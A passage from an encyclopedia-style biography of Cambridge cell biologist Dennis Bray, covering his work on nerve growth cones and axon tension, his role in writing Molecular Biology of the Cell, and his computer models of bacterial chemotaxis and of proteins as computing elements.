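# Dennis Bray: Cambridge cell biologist and writer on cells as computers

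## Training and research on growing nerve cells, 1967 to 1991

Dennis Bray (born 1939) is a British cell biologist and emeritus professor at the University of Cambridge. He spent the first part of his career studying how nerve cells grow and the second building computer models of how bacteria sense chemicals. The bacterial work led him to argue that the proteins inside a living cell form circuits that compute, and he made this case to general readers in *Wetware: A Computer in Every Living Cell* (2009). People began to ask him about intelligent machines because anyone who thinks a single cell computes will have views on what a machine would need to match a brain.

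King's College London's profile page, *Dennis Bray*, outlines his career. He took a PhD in biochemistry at MIT in 1967 and then trained as a neurobiologist with Stephen Kuffler at Harvard Medical School. By 1969 he was at the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, working under Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the geneticist Sydney Brenner. In 1972 he moved to the Council's Biophysics Unit in London, where he studied the outgrowth of nerve fibres. In 1991 a sabbatical at Caltech led him to leave the field for computer modelling, and he moved back to Cambridge.

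### The parts of a moving cell

An animal cell holds and changes its shape using its cytoskeleton, a network of protein filaments inside it. The protein actin forms thin, flexible filaments. In muscle, these slide past another protein, myosin, which uses chemical energy to pull on them. Microtubules are thicker, stiffer, hollow rods of the protein tubulin, and motor proteins carry cargo along them. Cell motility, the ability of a cell to crawl, swim or push out part of itself, depends in most animal cells on filaments like these growing, breaking down and sliding.

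A nerve cell's body stays roughly in place while a long fibre, the axon, grows toward a target that may be centimetres away. Biologists who grow nerve cells in a dish often call any such outgrowth a neurite, whether or not it becomes an axon. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal discovered the axon's moving tip in 1890. Tamariz and Varela-Echavarría (2015) recount in *The discovery of the growth cone* that he was examining the spinal cords of three- and four-day-old chick embryos when he saw that the tips of growing axons widened into a "cone-like lump", which he eventually named the growth cone. Cajal had only stained, dead tissue, so he had to infer the movement. In the first decade of the twentieth century, Ross Harrison grew nerve tissue in culture and could watch fibres lengthen from single cells.

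Biologists knew little about the structure and workings of the growth cone when Bray started. *An Integrated Cytoskeletal Model of Neurite Outgrowth* (Miller and Suter, 2018) describes it as they now understand it. Its front edge consists of thin sheets of membrane filled with a dense mesh of actin, and finger-like filopodia, each with a core of 15 to 20 actin filaments. Actin filaments lengthen at the front and push the membrane outwards. Myosin drags them back towards the axon, where other proteins take them apart. The cycle takes a few minutes. Microtubules fill the axon and reach into the middle of the cone.

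### Where a nerve fibre adds its surface

A nerve fibre needs more surface as it grows, and the cell could add it in several places. Suppose the fibre has length *L* and carries a mark at distance *x* from the cell body. If the cell adds all the new surface at the base, it pushes the whole fibre outwards and the mark moves as fast as the tip. If it adds surface evenly along the fibre, the mark moves at *x/L* times the speed of the tip, so a mark halfway along moves 50 micrometres while the tip moves 100. If it adds all the new surface at the tip, the mark stays where it is.

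Bray (1970), in *Surface Movements during the Growth of Single Explanted Neurons*, ran this test on single sympathetic neurons from rats (cells of the system that runs involuntary functions such as heart rate). He grew the neurons in culture, marked their fibres with particles of glass or of carmine, a red pigment, and filmed them by time-lapse. The particles made continual small jerky movements, and they shifted with the cell when the whole cell moved in the dish. But they stayed at about the same distance from the cell body, even over long periods in which the growth cone advanced more than 100 micrometres. Bray wrote that the most obvious explanation was that the cell deposits new fibre surface near the growing tip.

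He limited his conclusion to the surface "and perhaps the plasma membrane", the thin fatty film that encloses the cell. Particles on the outside do not directly show how the filaments inside move. Later work has complicated the picture. Miller and Suter describe experiments in which beads on the outside of axons, and the points where axons branch, crept forwards along with mitochondria docked on the internal skeleton, which suggests that the framework of the fibre moves as a body. *Neurite elongation is highly correlated with bulk forward translocation of microtubules*, a study of chick neurons and of large neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*, reports that the microtubules themselves advanced at the rate at which the neurite lengthened, about 22 micrometres an hour in the *Aplysia* cells.

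The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. According to Miller and Suter, microtubules more than about 200 micrometres behind the growth cone are stationary relative to the dish, and their speed rises closer to the cone, reaching about 25 micrometres an hour there. A particle well back on the fibre should therefore stay still, as Bray's did, while one close behind the tip should move. The experiments also used different kinds of cells on different surfaces, and grip on the surface affects how far back the stretching reaches. The 1970 experiment still looks sound as an observation about the older part of a fibre, but the inference that fibres grow only by adding material at the tip is now weaker.

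### Actin in the growth cone

If new surface is added at or near the tip, the next step is to look for the machinery that works there. By 1970 several groups using electron microscopes had seen filaments about 50 ångströms (five millionths of a millimetre) thick in many kinds of cell, and a mesh of them around the edge of the growing nerve tip. The filaments looked like the actin filaments of muscle, but this resemblance was weak evidence of what they did. Norman Wessells's group at Stanford published stronger evidence in a series of papers in 1970 and 1971.

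Kenneth Yamada and colleagues in the Stanford group gave growing neurons cytochalasin B, a drug that stops cells moving, and saw the growth cones retract. High concentrations of colchicine, which acts on microtubules, eventually made the axon itself retract. Tamariz and Varela-Echavarría credit these results with showing that actin filaments matter for the growth cone's shape and microtubules for the structure of the axon. In *Microfilaments in cellular and developmental processes* (1971), the group went further and proposed that everything cytochalasin stops, from the beating of heart cells to the crawling of cells across a surface, depends on contraction. Nobody would dispute this for heart muscle, but for the other processes the group was arguing by similarity, and the drug could have had more than one target.

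The filaments resembled actin, but neither the micrographs nor the drug could establish what protein they contained. In 1971 Richard Fine and Bray reported chemical evidence of actin in growing nerve cells. *Differences in the organization of actin*, a 1983 study of sensory neurons from chick embryos, located the protein within the cell using antibodies and a fluorescent compound that bind to it. Both attached strongly to the leading margins of growth cones and only very weakly to the neurites behind.

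King's College London credits Bray with discovering "actin, myosin and the role of mechanical tension in neurons". For actin and myosin, this is too generous if it means he discovered them alone. Microscopists had already seen the filaments, Wessells's group linked them to movement, and Fine and Bray identified their protein as actin. Puszkin, Berl and colleagues isolated a protein resembling a complex of actin and myosin from mammalian brain in 1968, and Keith Burridge and Bray purified and analysed brain myosin in 1975.

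Bray had meanwhile returned to the membrane. The particles had shown that the surface of an established fibre stays in place, but the sheets and fingers of membrane at the tip constantly come and go. Any account of growth has to explain how this moving surface leaves a still one behind it. Bray proposed a model of these membrane movements in *Nature* in 1973. Bray and Bunge (1973) also discussed the subject in *The Growth Cone in Neurite Extension*, a paper for a symposium on the locomotion of tissue cells. They compared the growth cone with the fibroblast, a crawling cell of connective tissue whose front edge also throws up ruffles of membrane. Miller and Suter still describe a growth cone as something much like a migrating cell, with the axon as a leash.

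### Growth under tension

The idea that pulling makes nerves grow was already old. Harrison wrote in 1935 of the "passive stretching" of axons that have reached their targets in an embryo and must lengthen as the body does, and Paul Weiss wrote in 1941 of "towing". Bray showed that an axon's tip also pulls on it earlier, while the axon is still growing toward its target, and then he applied a pull himself. He and Steven Heidemann of Michigan State University, the other main figure in the field, looked back on this work in *Tension-driven axon assembly* (Heidemann and Bray, 2015).

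In the first experiments, published in 1979, he recorded growth cones of single sympathetic neurons as they migrated away from the cell body, drawing out neurites behind them. To check that the neurites were under tension he analysed the geometry of the branching outgrowths. A neurite under tension behaves like a taut string. Where several meet at a junction that is not moving, their pulls must cancel, so that the tensions, each multiplied by the direction of its neurite, add up to zero:

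*T*₁**u**₁ + *T*₂**u**₂ + *T*₃**u**₃ = 0

This restricts the angles at which branches can meet, and the outgrowths fitted the pattern of a network under tension with its free ends anchored to the dish.

He could also steer a growth cone with a fine needle. When he pulled the neurite southwest, the cone advanced northeast, along the line of greatest tension. When he released the tension, the cone split in two, forming a branch. Heidemann and Bray still called this effect unexplained in 2015, and later evidence on branching doesn't fit easily with it. *Manipulation of Axonal Outgrowth via Exogenous Low Forces* credits Bray with reporting that tension promotes branching, and its research group found more branches on hippocampal neurons (from a part of the brain involved in memory) after two days of gentle pulling. Both pulling and releasing may trigger branching, perhaps through different mechanisms.

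Bray did the more direct experiment in 1984. *Understanding, engineering, and modulating the growth of neural networks*, a review, credits him with the first experimental evidence that an external pull makes an axon elongate. In this and later experiments in the 1980s, the experimenter used an electrode to lift the end of a neurite off the dish and draw it away under controlled conditions. Heidemann and Bray report that the resulting axon had a normal diameter and the usual cytoskeleton, and could go on growing by its own growth cone afterwards. A pull could also start a new axon where there had been none.

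Heidemann's group and others then measured the effect in chick sensory and forebrain neurons, and in rat neurons from the hippocampus and retina. The rate of lengthening rose in direct proportion to the tension, with a correlation above 0.9 in 97 per cent of trials. This can be written as d*L*/d*t* = *kT*, where *L* is the axon's length, *T* is the tension and *k* is a constant for the cell. An axon keeps lengthening for as long as the pull lasts, like a dashpot (the oil-filled damper on a door closer), whereas a spring under a steady load stretches to a new length and stops.

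Pfister, Smith and colleagues grew nerve cells from rat embryos across two overlapping membranes and used a motor to pull the membranes slowly apart. The axons lengthened by about 400 micrometres an hour, some ten times the usual pace of a growth cone. After two weeks they were around 10 centimetres long and 30 per cent thicker than axons that had grown without being pulled, and they still conducted electrical signals. In *Mechanical tension can specify axonal fate* (2002), Lamoureux, Heidemann and colleagues reported that towing a minor process of a hippocampal neuron turned it into an axon, even when the cell already had one.

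All this is strong evidence that an outside pull can drive growth. It is less clear whether a growth cone's own pull sets its speed. Miller and Suter discuss a study that found no strong correlation between the force growth cones exert on a surface and how fast they advance, and in which the slowest often pulled hardest.

In 1988 Bray and John White published a hypothesis in *Science* that they called cortical flow. The cortex of an animal cell is the layer of actin and myosin just under its membrane. A region of cortex that contracts harder than its neighbours draws material towards itself, so differences in tension make the cortex flow from slack regions to tight ones. In some cells the material then returns through the interior. Bray and White proposed that this one process underlies the crawling of cells, the advance of growth cones, the gathering of surface molecules into a cap on white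 blood cells, and the pinching in two of a dividing cell. They based the hypothesis mostly on other people's observations. It emphasised differences in tension within a cell, whereas the earlier experiments had dealt with the pull on a fibre as a whole.

The forces that Miller and Suter report for chick sensory neurons fit that way of thinking. They treat the growth cone and the axon as two contracting compartments in series, with internal forces *F*g and *F*a and viscosities *η*g and *η*a. The net pull measured from outside is

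*F*net = (*F*g*η*a + *F*a*η*g) / (*η*g + *η*a)

If the two compartments are equally viscous, the force of the whole cell is the average of their forces. The measured forces were about 2 nanonewtons in the central part of the cone and 0.6 along the axon, and their average, 1.3, matches the force the whole cell produced. When both compartments contract equally hard, the cell pulls strongly on the dish but does not advance. It advances when the cone pulls harder than the axon behind it, so growth can speed up if the cone tightens or the axon relaxes.

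### The traffic-jam proposal and later evidence

Bray and Heidemann had once favoured the view that the axon is a solid with a fluid-like tip, but by 2015, as Miller and Suter note, they had come to see it as fluid throughout. They still did not know what in the axon responds to a pull by building more axon, a question their own experiments had raised decades before. Most known ways cells sense force involve their grip on a surface, but a towed axon often hangs free in the culture medium, so Heidemann and Bray concluded that the sensor must lie entirely within the axon.

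Their answer, which they offered as speculation, starts from the fact that short pieces of microtubule travel rapidly in both directions along an axon and can join the longer, stationary ones. They suggested the following sequence:

1. A pull makes the axon slightly thinner. It draws the long microtubules apart lengthwise and squeezes them together sideways.
2. The gaps between them become too narrow for the travelling pieces, which pile up in a "traffic jam" at the thin place.
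3. The trapped pieces attach to the free ends of the long microtubules and fill the gaps.
4. Other proteins bind to the new lengths and space them out again. The axon regains its width, transport resumes, and the axon is longer than before.

The scheme is attractive because it delivers material to the place that needs it without a separate signal. Its weak point is the first step, the thinning of the axon. Towed axons end up with a normal diameter, so the thinning has to be brief, and the evidence for it came partly from failed experiments. In every series some neurites thinned and broke, most noticeably when the pull was fast. Other researchers had also rapidly frozen stretched nerves and found the filaments packed together at the thin places. A later study, *Coupled circumferential and axial tension driven by actin and myosin*, reported that axons narrowed under stretch, but it stretched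 them to 120 per cent of their length in under a minute. The paper contrasts this with slow towing, the case the proposal has to explain, in which axons grow in width as well as length.

Experiments that pull on axons with magnetic particles come closest to a test of this idea. In *Axonal plasticity in response to active forces generated through magnetic nano-pulling* (2023), pulled axons developed a higher density of microtubules, followed by an accumulation of organelles and signalling vesicles and more local protein synthesis. Heidemann and Bray would predict the gain in microtubules, but the other results fit less well with a jam. *Nano-pulling stimulates axon regeneration in dorsal root ganglia*, a follow-up on clusters of sensory neurons, describes the extra microtubules as increasing the transport of vesicles and organelles, whereas a jam should at first slow it. *Mathematical models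 of neuronal growth* cites other, conflicting measurements, with one group finding faster vesicle transport under higher tension and another finding that strain reduced fast transport.

A brief blockage followed by a recovery could produce either result, depending on when the experimenter looked. Vesicles and organelles are also the wrong cargo to track, because the proposal concerns short pieces of microtubule. Testing it would require following those pieces through a single stretch of axon during a slow pull, while measuring the axon's width, to see whether they stop where it narrows.

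## The textbooks and Cell Movements, 1979 to 2009

While Bray was studying tension in growing nerve fibres, he was also helping to write *Molecular Biology of the Cell* (1983), which became a standard university textbook. James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Crick, started the project. The other four co-authors were Bruce Alberts, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF); Martin Raff, an immunologist turned neurobiologist at University College London; Keith Roberts, a plant cell biologist; and Julian Lewis, who wrote on how embryos develop. Alberts explained how Bray joined in a 2012 oral history available from the Lasker Foundation, but this is one participant's memory of events more than thirty years earlier.

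### Watson's plan and the missing first chapter

Watson began gathering authors for a textbook in about 1977, when molecular biology and cell biology were still separate fields. Cell biologists described the structures they saw through microscopes. Alberts, who came from molecular biology, recalled buying a small cell biology textbook and finding it completely foreign. Watson thought biologists now knew enough to explain cell structures in terms of molecules, and that a good textbook would unite the two fields.

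He also told his recruits that writing the book would be easy. Each author would draft a chapter or two on a subject he knew, outside experts would supply the rest, and the authors would edit the result. Raff recalls the sales pitch in *James Watson recruits us to write Molecular Biology of the Cell*, which he recorded for Web of Stories in 2000. Watson told him that somebody else would soon make any discovery Raff might make in the laboratory, but that nobody else would write this book. He said it would take a summer or two at his house on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts.

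Raff and Alberts both say that almost everything the outside experts sent in was unusable, and that the authors had to write nearly all of the book themselves. Alberts thought the experts knew their subjects too well to explain them to a student. He remembered one exception, a chapter by Lewis, and the group made Lewis an author because of it.

Robert Goldman, the first person assigned to write the book's opening, could not produce a chapter that satisfied the others. In the summer of 1979 they turned to Keith Porter, a very senior cell biologist. Alberts doubted that Porter wrote anything himself, because Porter would arrive with pages that he attributed to someone he called "the boy". Alberts thought the pages were horrible. He added that he could say this because Porter was dead, so Porter never had the chance to give his side.

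Bray was the last author to join, after Porter. Alberts said the group needed someone for the first section and that "Dennis writes at this level very well". By his account, Bray wrote a lot of the introductory material and also did editing.

Alberts does not say who suggested Bray. Raff is a plausible link, since he and Bray both worked in London and Bray had already published with members of Raff's group. Raff's bibliography in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* lists a 1978 paper on tetanus toxin as a marker for nerve cells in culture. Its authors include Rhona Mirsky and her student Linda Wendon, both in Raff's group, and Bray, who is listed last.

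Raff's recollections neither support nor contradict the story of Bray's arrival, because he does not mention Bray in the recorded talk and thanks his co-authors only as a group in the memoir. His account differs from Alberts's in small ways. Raff recalls Watson proposing in his original pitch that Alberts write about the cell nucleus. Alberts says that Joseph Sambrook of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had that job first and dropped out after perhaps a year, and that Watson and Raff telephoned in the spring of 1978 to ask Alberts to take over. Raff seems to have combined the two stages. He also says in the talk that the work took seven years, and in the memoir he describes six summers of work, with two or three other meetings a year. In an interview with the US National Center for Science Education (NCSE), Alberts dates the book meetings to 1978 to 1982. Raff may have been counting from Watson's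 first approach until publication, which would explain much of the difference.

Roberts kept a tally, which is better evidence of the amount of work than memory. Before the first edition came out, the authors had spent more than 365 days together, working twelve to sixteen hours a day in the same room. They usually met for a month at a time, mostly in England. Bray joined in the summer of 1979 at the earliest, so he cannot have been there for all of those days. A photograph in UCSF's *Molecular Biology of the Cell* gallery shows him at work in Raff's London house with the other five and the publisher, Gavin Borden of Garland.

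### How the authors wrote it

Alberts and Raff had worked out the method in the summer of 1978, before Bray arrived. Each wrote a chapter on his own subject, biochemistry for Alberts and immunology for Raff, and gave it to the other to mark up. Raff had trained as a doctor and knew almost no chemistry, and Alberts knew no immunology, so each could spot places where a student would get lost that an expert would have missed. They kept exchanging revisions until they had two model chapters. Eventually each trusted the other enough to have the changes typed in without checking them.

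The authors still needed specialists to check the facts, because a reader who doesn't know the subject can judge only whether a passage is clear. Alberts had to write about the endoplasmic reticulum and the Golgi apparatus, the membrane compartments in which a cell makes and sorts many of its proteins, and he joked that he had never heard of them. He made up theories of how they worked and sent the drafts to George Palade, an authority on both. Palade would reply that this was very interesting and then list ten facts that contradicted it.

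Revision was so important in this system that willingness to do it determined who stayed. Alberts found that some excellent scientists wrote brilliant first drafts but had no interest in rewriting them. He said Watson was one of them and wrote very little of the book. Bray's editing was therefore a larger contribution than the word might suggest. His share is hard to measure, though, because several other people could have revised a passage he drafted, and he revised theirs.

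Roberts drew the figures during the writing. He had learned to do this at seventeen, as a technician in Watson's laboratory at Harvard, where he took over the drawings for Watson's earlier textbook, *Molecular Biology of the Gene*. The others gave him bad scribbles, and he turned them into clean drawings of the ideas behind them. Kessin writes in *The Story of Molecular Biology of the Cell* that they often revised the pictures as the text changed. A conventional illustrator receives a finished manuscript and so cannot affect the explanation.

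The authors also tried to leave out every fact that readers did not need. Alberts thought this the hardest part of the job, since it takes a good scientist to know what is unimportant. He believed it was why the book outsold its rivals, though he was not a neutral judge. The authors came to recognise that they had kept the explanations short by dropping most of the experiments behind them, so students learned what biologists believed but not how they had found it out. Two other scientists, John Wilson and Tim Hunt, wrote a companion volume of problems to restore some of that reasoning.

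The book grew over time, even though its authors left things out. The first edition had 1,146 numbered pages and the fourth, in 2002, had 1,463. Alberts admitted that they "cheated" on the fifth by moving the last five chapters to a disc, and teachers still complained that there was too much material.

The first edition sold far better than its publisher expected. According to Kessin, Borden's wife Libby, who owned Garland with him, had expected to sell about a hundred copies in the first few weeks, and the firm sold tens of thousands in six months. Some of the buyers were scientists catching up on a field they had never studied. One was Davies, a hospital pathologist in Bristol who had bought his own copy. In a review also titled *Molecular Biology of the Cell* (Davies, 1983), he called the book "undoubtedly a landmark" for students and teachers of preclinical medicine, praised its clarity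 and coloured diagrams, and thought it ridiculously cheap. By 2012 Alberts put total sales at over two million.

Writing the book could also change how its authors thought about their own science. In the interview *Scientist Citizen* (Gitschier, 2012), Alberts says he was drafting the chapter on proteins when he suddenly saw how general one mechanism was. In this mechanism, a protein splits ATP, the cell's main energy-carrying molecule, and the reaction drives the protein through a series of shapes in one direction only, which lets it do work. Bray's later case for cells as computers also starts from proteins that change shape. He has made no comparable statement that the textbook led him to it, and his own research would have given him plenty of reason to think about proteins that way.

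### Editions and the shorter book

Bray co-wrote the first three editions of *Molecular Biology of the Cell*, published in 1983, 1989 and 1994. According to the list of Alberts's publications in UCSF's *Books*, Alexander Johnson and Peter Walter joined as authors for the fourth edition in 2002, and Bray and Watson were no longer authors. Johnson and Walter had earned their places by drafting chapters for the third edition and taking criticism well. Alberts gives no reason for Bray's departure.

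Bray remained a textbook author after that, because by then there was a second book. Ruth Adams of Garland, who was not a scientist, had long been asking for what Alberts called a "dumbed-down version". The authors were too busy finishing the first edition of the large book to consider it. They eventually started work between editions and expected it to be quick. They took the most essential parts of each chapter, pasted them together and wrote a few connecting passages.

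Miranda Robertson, a professional science editor who had worked at *Nature*, then organised a test in which Garland's authors paid students taking a course to read the shortened text and met them to hear what they disliked and could not follow. The students' answers showed that the shortened text did not work. Readers with less background need more explanation of each idea, and cutting sentences from a text written for advanced students gives them less. The authors wrote the book almost from scratch, and Robertson edited their chapters so heavily that Alberts said she almost rewrote them. *Essential Cell Biology* came out in 1998 with about a quarter as many words as the large book.

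For the large book, Alberts and Raff had stood in for students by reading outside their own fields. That probably worked less well after nearly twenty years on the project, since by then each had read the other's subjects many times. Real students took over that role. Alberts said in 2012 that the small book was selling more copies than the large one. He recommended reading the small book's version of a difficult chapter first, and admitted that he could not remember most of the large book's chapter on cell signalling a year after reading it.

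Bray's name is on the first four editions of *Essential Cell Biology* (1998, 2003, 2009 and 2014). The third came out in the same year as *Wetware*, and Garland Science's *Authors* page for it lists him as one of eight authors. He is not an author of the fifth edition (2019), but a credit line in Zócalo Public Square's *I Turn Science Into Art* still lists him as one of that edition's copyright holders, which suggests that the book kept some of the material he had worked on. Alberts does not separately describe Bray's part in the shorter book.

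### Cell Movements

Bray wrote one textbook alone, *Cell Movements* (Garland, 1992), a 406-page book on the subject of his own research. A second edition, subtitled *From Molecules to Motility*, followed in 2000, though the publisher gives its copyright date as 2001. It had updated text and completely redrawn artwork.

Bray (2000) begins *Cell movements* with the movements themselves, although the subtitle suggests that the book starts with molecules. The first three of the twenty chapters cover cells that swim, cells that migrate over surfaces, and cell behaviour. They appear to make up the first part, "Cell Movements in the Light Microscope", which is 60 pages long according to the contents list on the publisher's page. Readers therefore learn about the movements before any of the proteins that explain them.

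The second part, on the molecular basis of movement, is by far the longest at 214 pages. It introduces the cytoskeleton and then covers its components in turn. The chapters on actin and myosin lead into accounts of how fibroblasts crawl and muscle contracts. Those on microtubules lead into accounts of how cells move material internally, separate their chromosomes when they divide, and beat their cilia, the fine hairs with which some cells swim or move fluid. The second part also has a chapter on bacteria, although many of them swim by turning a rigid propeller, which requires neither actin nor microtubules. The last 78 pages return to the whole cell, and the closing chapters cover cell mechanics, cell shape and the movements of cells in embryos.

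The book has no separate chapter on nerve cells, although Bray had studied them for about twenty years. This is because it is arranged by mechanism, and a growth cone moves much as other crawling cells do.

Reviewers judged the first edition as a teaching book. According to extracts on the bookseller AbeBooks's site, the *Nature* reviewer found it comprehensive, up to date and very valuable for graduate teaching, and the *Cell* reviewer called it "thoughtful and well-designed". A publisher would choose extracts like these and leave out any complaints. In Bray (2001), *Cell Movements From Molecules to Motility*, the publisher describes the second edition as a book for advanced undergraduates and for professionals who want an overview.

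Researchers also used *Cell Movements*. In *What does a cell know and how does it know it*, Martinez Arias (2012), then a geneticist at Cambridge, calls the book excellent and says it guided many of his colleagues into the structure and function of the cytoskeleton. He was writing mainly to recommend *Wetware*, and he adds that *Cell Movements* had already explored some of the same issues in detail, though he does not name them.

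Martinez Arias was probably thinking of the second edition when he made that remark, because he includes the subtitle, which the library record for the 1992 edition lacks. By 2000 Bray had been building computer models for most of a decade, and any overlap with *Wetware* could have come from that work. None of the twenty chapter titles mentions signalling or computation. The chapters on cell behaviour and on bacteria are the most likely to contain such material, because a bacterium that swims towards food has to detect the food and adjust its course.

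The two books are more clearly connected by the kind of explanation they offer. According to its publisher, *Cell Movements* aims to show how complex movements arise from the properties and behaviour of molecules. Bray later tried to explain a cell's responses to its surroundings in the same way. That explanation needs a list of the proteins involved and the forces they exert, but also an account of how one protein's state changes another's, and how quickly.

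## From nerve cells to simulated bacteria, 1990 to 2008

Before he worked on bacteria, Bray was comparing signalling proteins to neural networks, which are computer models made of many simple units loosely based on nerve cells. King's College London dates his change of field to 1991, after the Caltech sabbatical, but his paper "Intracellular signalling as a parallel distributed process" came out in 1990. Its title echoes *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a 1986 work by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others that helped revive research on neural networks. The comparison also reached students through a passage on the same theme in the signalling chapter of the textbook *Molecular Biology of the Cell*. *Generalizing Neural Networks to Model Cell Signalling*, a page on a Virginia university's website, pairs that passage with the 1990 paper.

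A unit in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a function *f* that levels off at high values:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

A training procedure adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are right. The result is spread over so many weights that losing one unit usually does little harm. Bray applied this scheme to the cell. In his version, proteins correspond to the units, the strengths of their reactions with other proteins to the weights, and natural selection to the training procedure.

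Bray probably chose bacteria because nearly all the proteins involved in chemotaxis, movement towards or away from chemicals, were known for the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. A growth cone also combines many cues as it steers, and he was still using it as an example of cellular information processing in 1995, but nobody could list all the proteins involved. In Lab News' *International computing prize goes to UK scientist* (2006), he called bacterial chemotaxis "one of the few examples where we know all the individual components".

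Bray did most of the new work in Cambridge's Department of Zoology, the address on his 1995 and 1998 papers. Cambridge formed its Department of Physiology, Development and Neuroscience in 2006, and a biographical note from about that time on an Oxford University site lists him as a still-active emeritus professor in the new department.

### How *E. coli* finds food

An *E. coli* cell is about two micrometres long and cannot steer. While its flagellar motors turn anticlockwise it swims smoothly, and when they turn clockwise it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It makes progress by putting off the next tumble when conditions are improving. The signal that controls this takes the following route:

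1. Receptors in the membrane bind particular chemicals. The receptor Tar binds the amino acid aspartate, an attractant. Inside the cell, the receptors sit in a complex with two other proteins, CheW and CheA.
2. CheA is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins. It puts phosphate on itself and hands it to a small messenger protein, CheY. When aspartate binds to the receptor, CheA slows down.
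3. CheY carrying a phosphate (CheYp) diffuses to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. Another protein, CheZ, keeps stripping the phosphate off, so the level of CheYp falls soon after CheA slows.
4. With less CheYp about, the motors turn anticlockwise for longer and the cell keeps going the way it was going. The signal takes less than a tenth of a second to travel from receptor to motor.
5. Over the next several seconds the cell adapts. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which pushes CheA's activity back up, and CheB removes them. CheB works best when CheA has given it a phosphate, so a slow CheA means a slow CheB, and methyl groups build up until CheA recovers.

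The difference in speed between the fourth and fifth steps lets the cell compare the present with the recent past. The number of methyl groups, up to four per receptor, reflects the aspartate concentration a few seconds ago, while binding reflects the concentration now. The cell soon stops responding to a steady level of aspartate but keeps swimming straight while the level rises.

A simulation is much easier to judge when all the parts of the system are known. A wrong answer from a model of a poorly known pathway could always be due to a missing protein, but in chemotaxis it points to a wrong number or an unnoticed interaction. Biologists had also measured many of the reaction rates and made mutants that lacked each protein or produced too much of it. The modeller can make the same change in the program and check whether the simulated cell behaves like the mutant. A simulated cell without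 CheY, for example, should never tumble.

### The first simulations

Bray's partners at Caltech were Robert Bourret and Melvin Simon. Simon, a biochemist by training, had joined the Caltech faculty in 1982, according to Caltech Archives' *Melvin I. Simon Oral History Interview*. In 1993 the three published a program that simulated the fast part of the response, from receptor to motor, without adaptation. It reproduced the behaviour of more than thirty mutants but got some others wrong, and its response to aspartate was too weak. They therefore suggested that the real pathway contained interactions nobody had yet identified.

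Some of the awkward mutants made too much of one protein. Bray and Bourret (1995), in *Computer analysis of the binding reactions leading to a transmembrane receptor-linked multiprotein complex*, analysed how receptors, CheW and CheA bind to form a complex with two molecules of each. Calculations like these easily show effects that are hard to guess from a diagram. For example, too much of a linking protein can leave a cell with fewer complete complexes, because the proteins it should join each bind a separate copy of it.

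The program, called BCT, had reached version 4.3 by June 2003. DOQCS's *Chemotaxis*, an entry in an Indian database of signalling models, describes an outsider's attempt to rebuild the original model from the files for version 1.1. The rebuilt model's swimming bias, the fraction of time the motor spends turning anticlockwise, never reached 0.7, whereas Bray's later work puts the bias of an undisturbed cell at about 0.85. The rebuilt model's response to a five-second pulse of aspartate also lagged. It is unclear from the entry whether the fault lay in the original files or in the transcription.

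### Proteins as circuit elements

Bray (1995) made the general case in *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells*, a review in *Nature* that takes most of its evidence from other researchers' biochemistry.

It starts from allostery, in which a molecule that binds at one place on a protein changes the protein's shape and so its activity somewhere else. Aspartate transcarbamoylase, an enzyme that starts the production of some building blocks of DNA and RNA, switches between an active and an inactive shape. The two substances it works on favour the active shape. CTP, one of the end products, favours the inactive one, so the enzyme shuts down when the cell has enough CTP. In Bray's terms, the enzyme has three inputs and one output.

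Such a protein is a better switch if its subunits influence one another. A standard formula gives the active fraction at concentration *c* as

*c*ʰ / (*K*ʰ + *c*ʰ)

where *K* is the concentration at which half the molecules are active and *h*, the Hill coefficient, measures how strongly the subunits cooperate. When *h* is 1, the concentration has to rise 81-fold to take the active fraction from 10 to 90 per cent. When *h* is 4, a threefold rise will do it. A protein that is active only when two kinases have each added a phosphate behaves roughly like an AND gate, the logic element that is on only if both inputs are on. If one phosphate is enough, it behaves like an OR gate.

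Bray then links proteins together, and his examples cover most of what an engineer would want from a circuit:

- **Amplification.** One activated kinase can modify many target molecules, and the targets may be kinases themselves. In the eye, light striking one molecule of rhodopsin can lead to the destruction of 100,000 molecules of the messenger cGMP.
- **Integration.** Glycogen synthase, which builds the liver's store of sugar, has at least ten sites for phosphate, and six or more kinases act on them. Its activity reflects all of them together.
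- **Storage.** CaM kinase II, abundant in the brain, switches on when calcium rises and adds phosphate to itself. Past a certain level it stays on after the calcium has gone.

He and S. Lay had also tested the idea that evolution trains such circuits. They simulated two identical receptors that acted on one target protein, and looked for a circuit that responded most strongly at one chosen concentration of the signal. The program changed the seven rate constants at random and kept any change that brought the response closer to the goal. It arrived at the same design from every starting point. One receptor came to bind the signal tightly and switch the target on, while the other bound it weakly and, at high concentrations, tied up the target without switching it on. This shows that blind variation with selection can tune a small circuit, though selection on a real cell would act on many traits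 at once.

Bray saw limits to the comparison. He thought it wrong to describe proteins that build structures or produce movement as computing devices, even though many are allosteric. He also thought that signalling proteins resemble the units of an artificial network more closely than real neurons do, because a neuron's handling of electrical signals is far more complicated than one protein's response curve. But a cell's network has no clear edges, its units differ from one another, and their speeds vary enormously. The difference he stressed most was that no wires connect proteins. A signal passes when molecules touch, so the connections depend on diffusion, except where proteins sit together in a complex like the one around CheA.

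Timsit and Bennequin (2019) take up this exception in *Nervous-Like Circuits in the Ribosome Facts, Hypotheses and Perspectives*, applying Bray's comparison to the ribosome, the particle that makes proteins. The ribosome's own proteins stay in permanent contact, which removes the problem of diffusion. But Timsit and Bennequin point out that these proteins also stabilize the ribosome's structure, a job that networks of neurons do not have. Their proposal is still a hypothesis based on the proteins' shapes and contacts.

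### Why the receptors cluster

The weak response in the 1993 model was still a problem in 1998. Measured reaction rates implied that the lowest concentration of aspartate *E. coli* could detect should be about 220 nanomolar, but experiments on living cells put the threshold near 2 nanomolar, about a hundred times lower. The cell's response to the sugar ribose was also puzzling. The ribose receptor makes up only about 1 per cent of the receptors, so if each receptor contributed separately, the cell should hardly respond to ribose.

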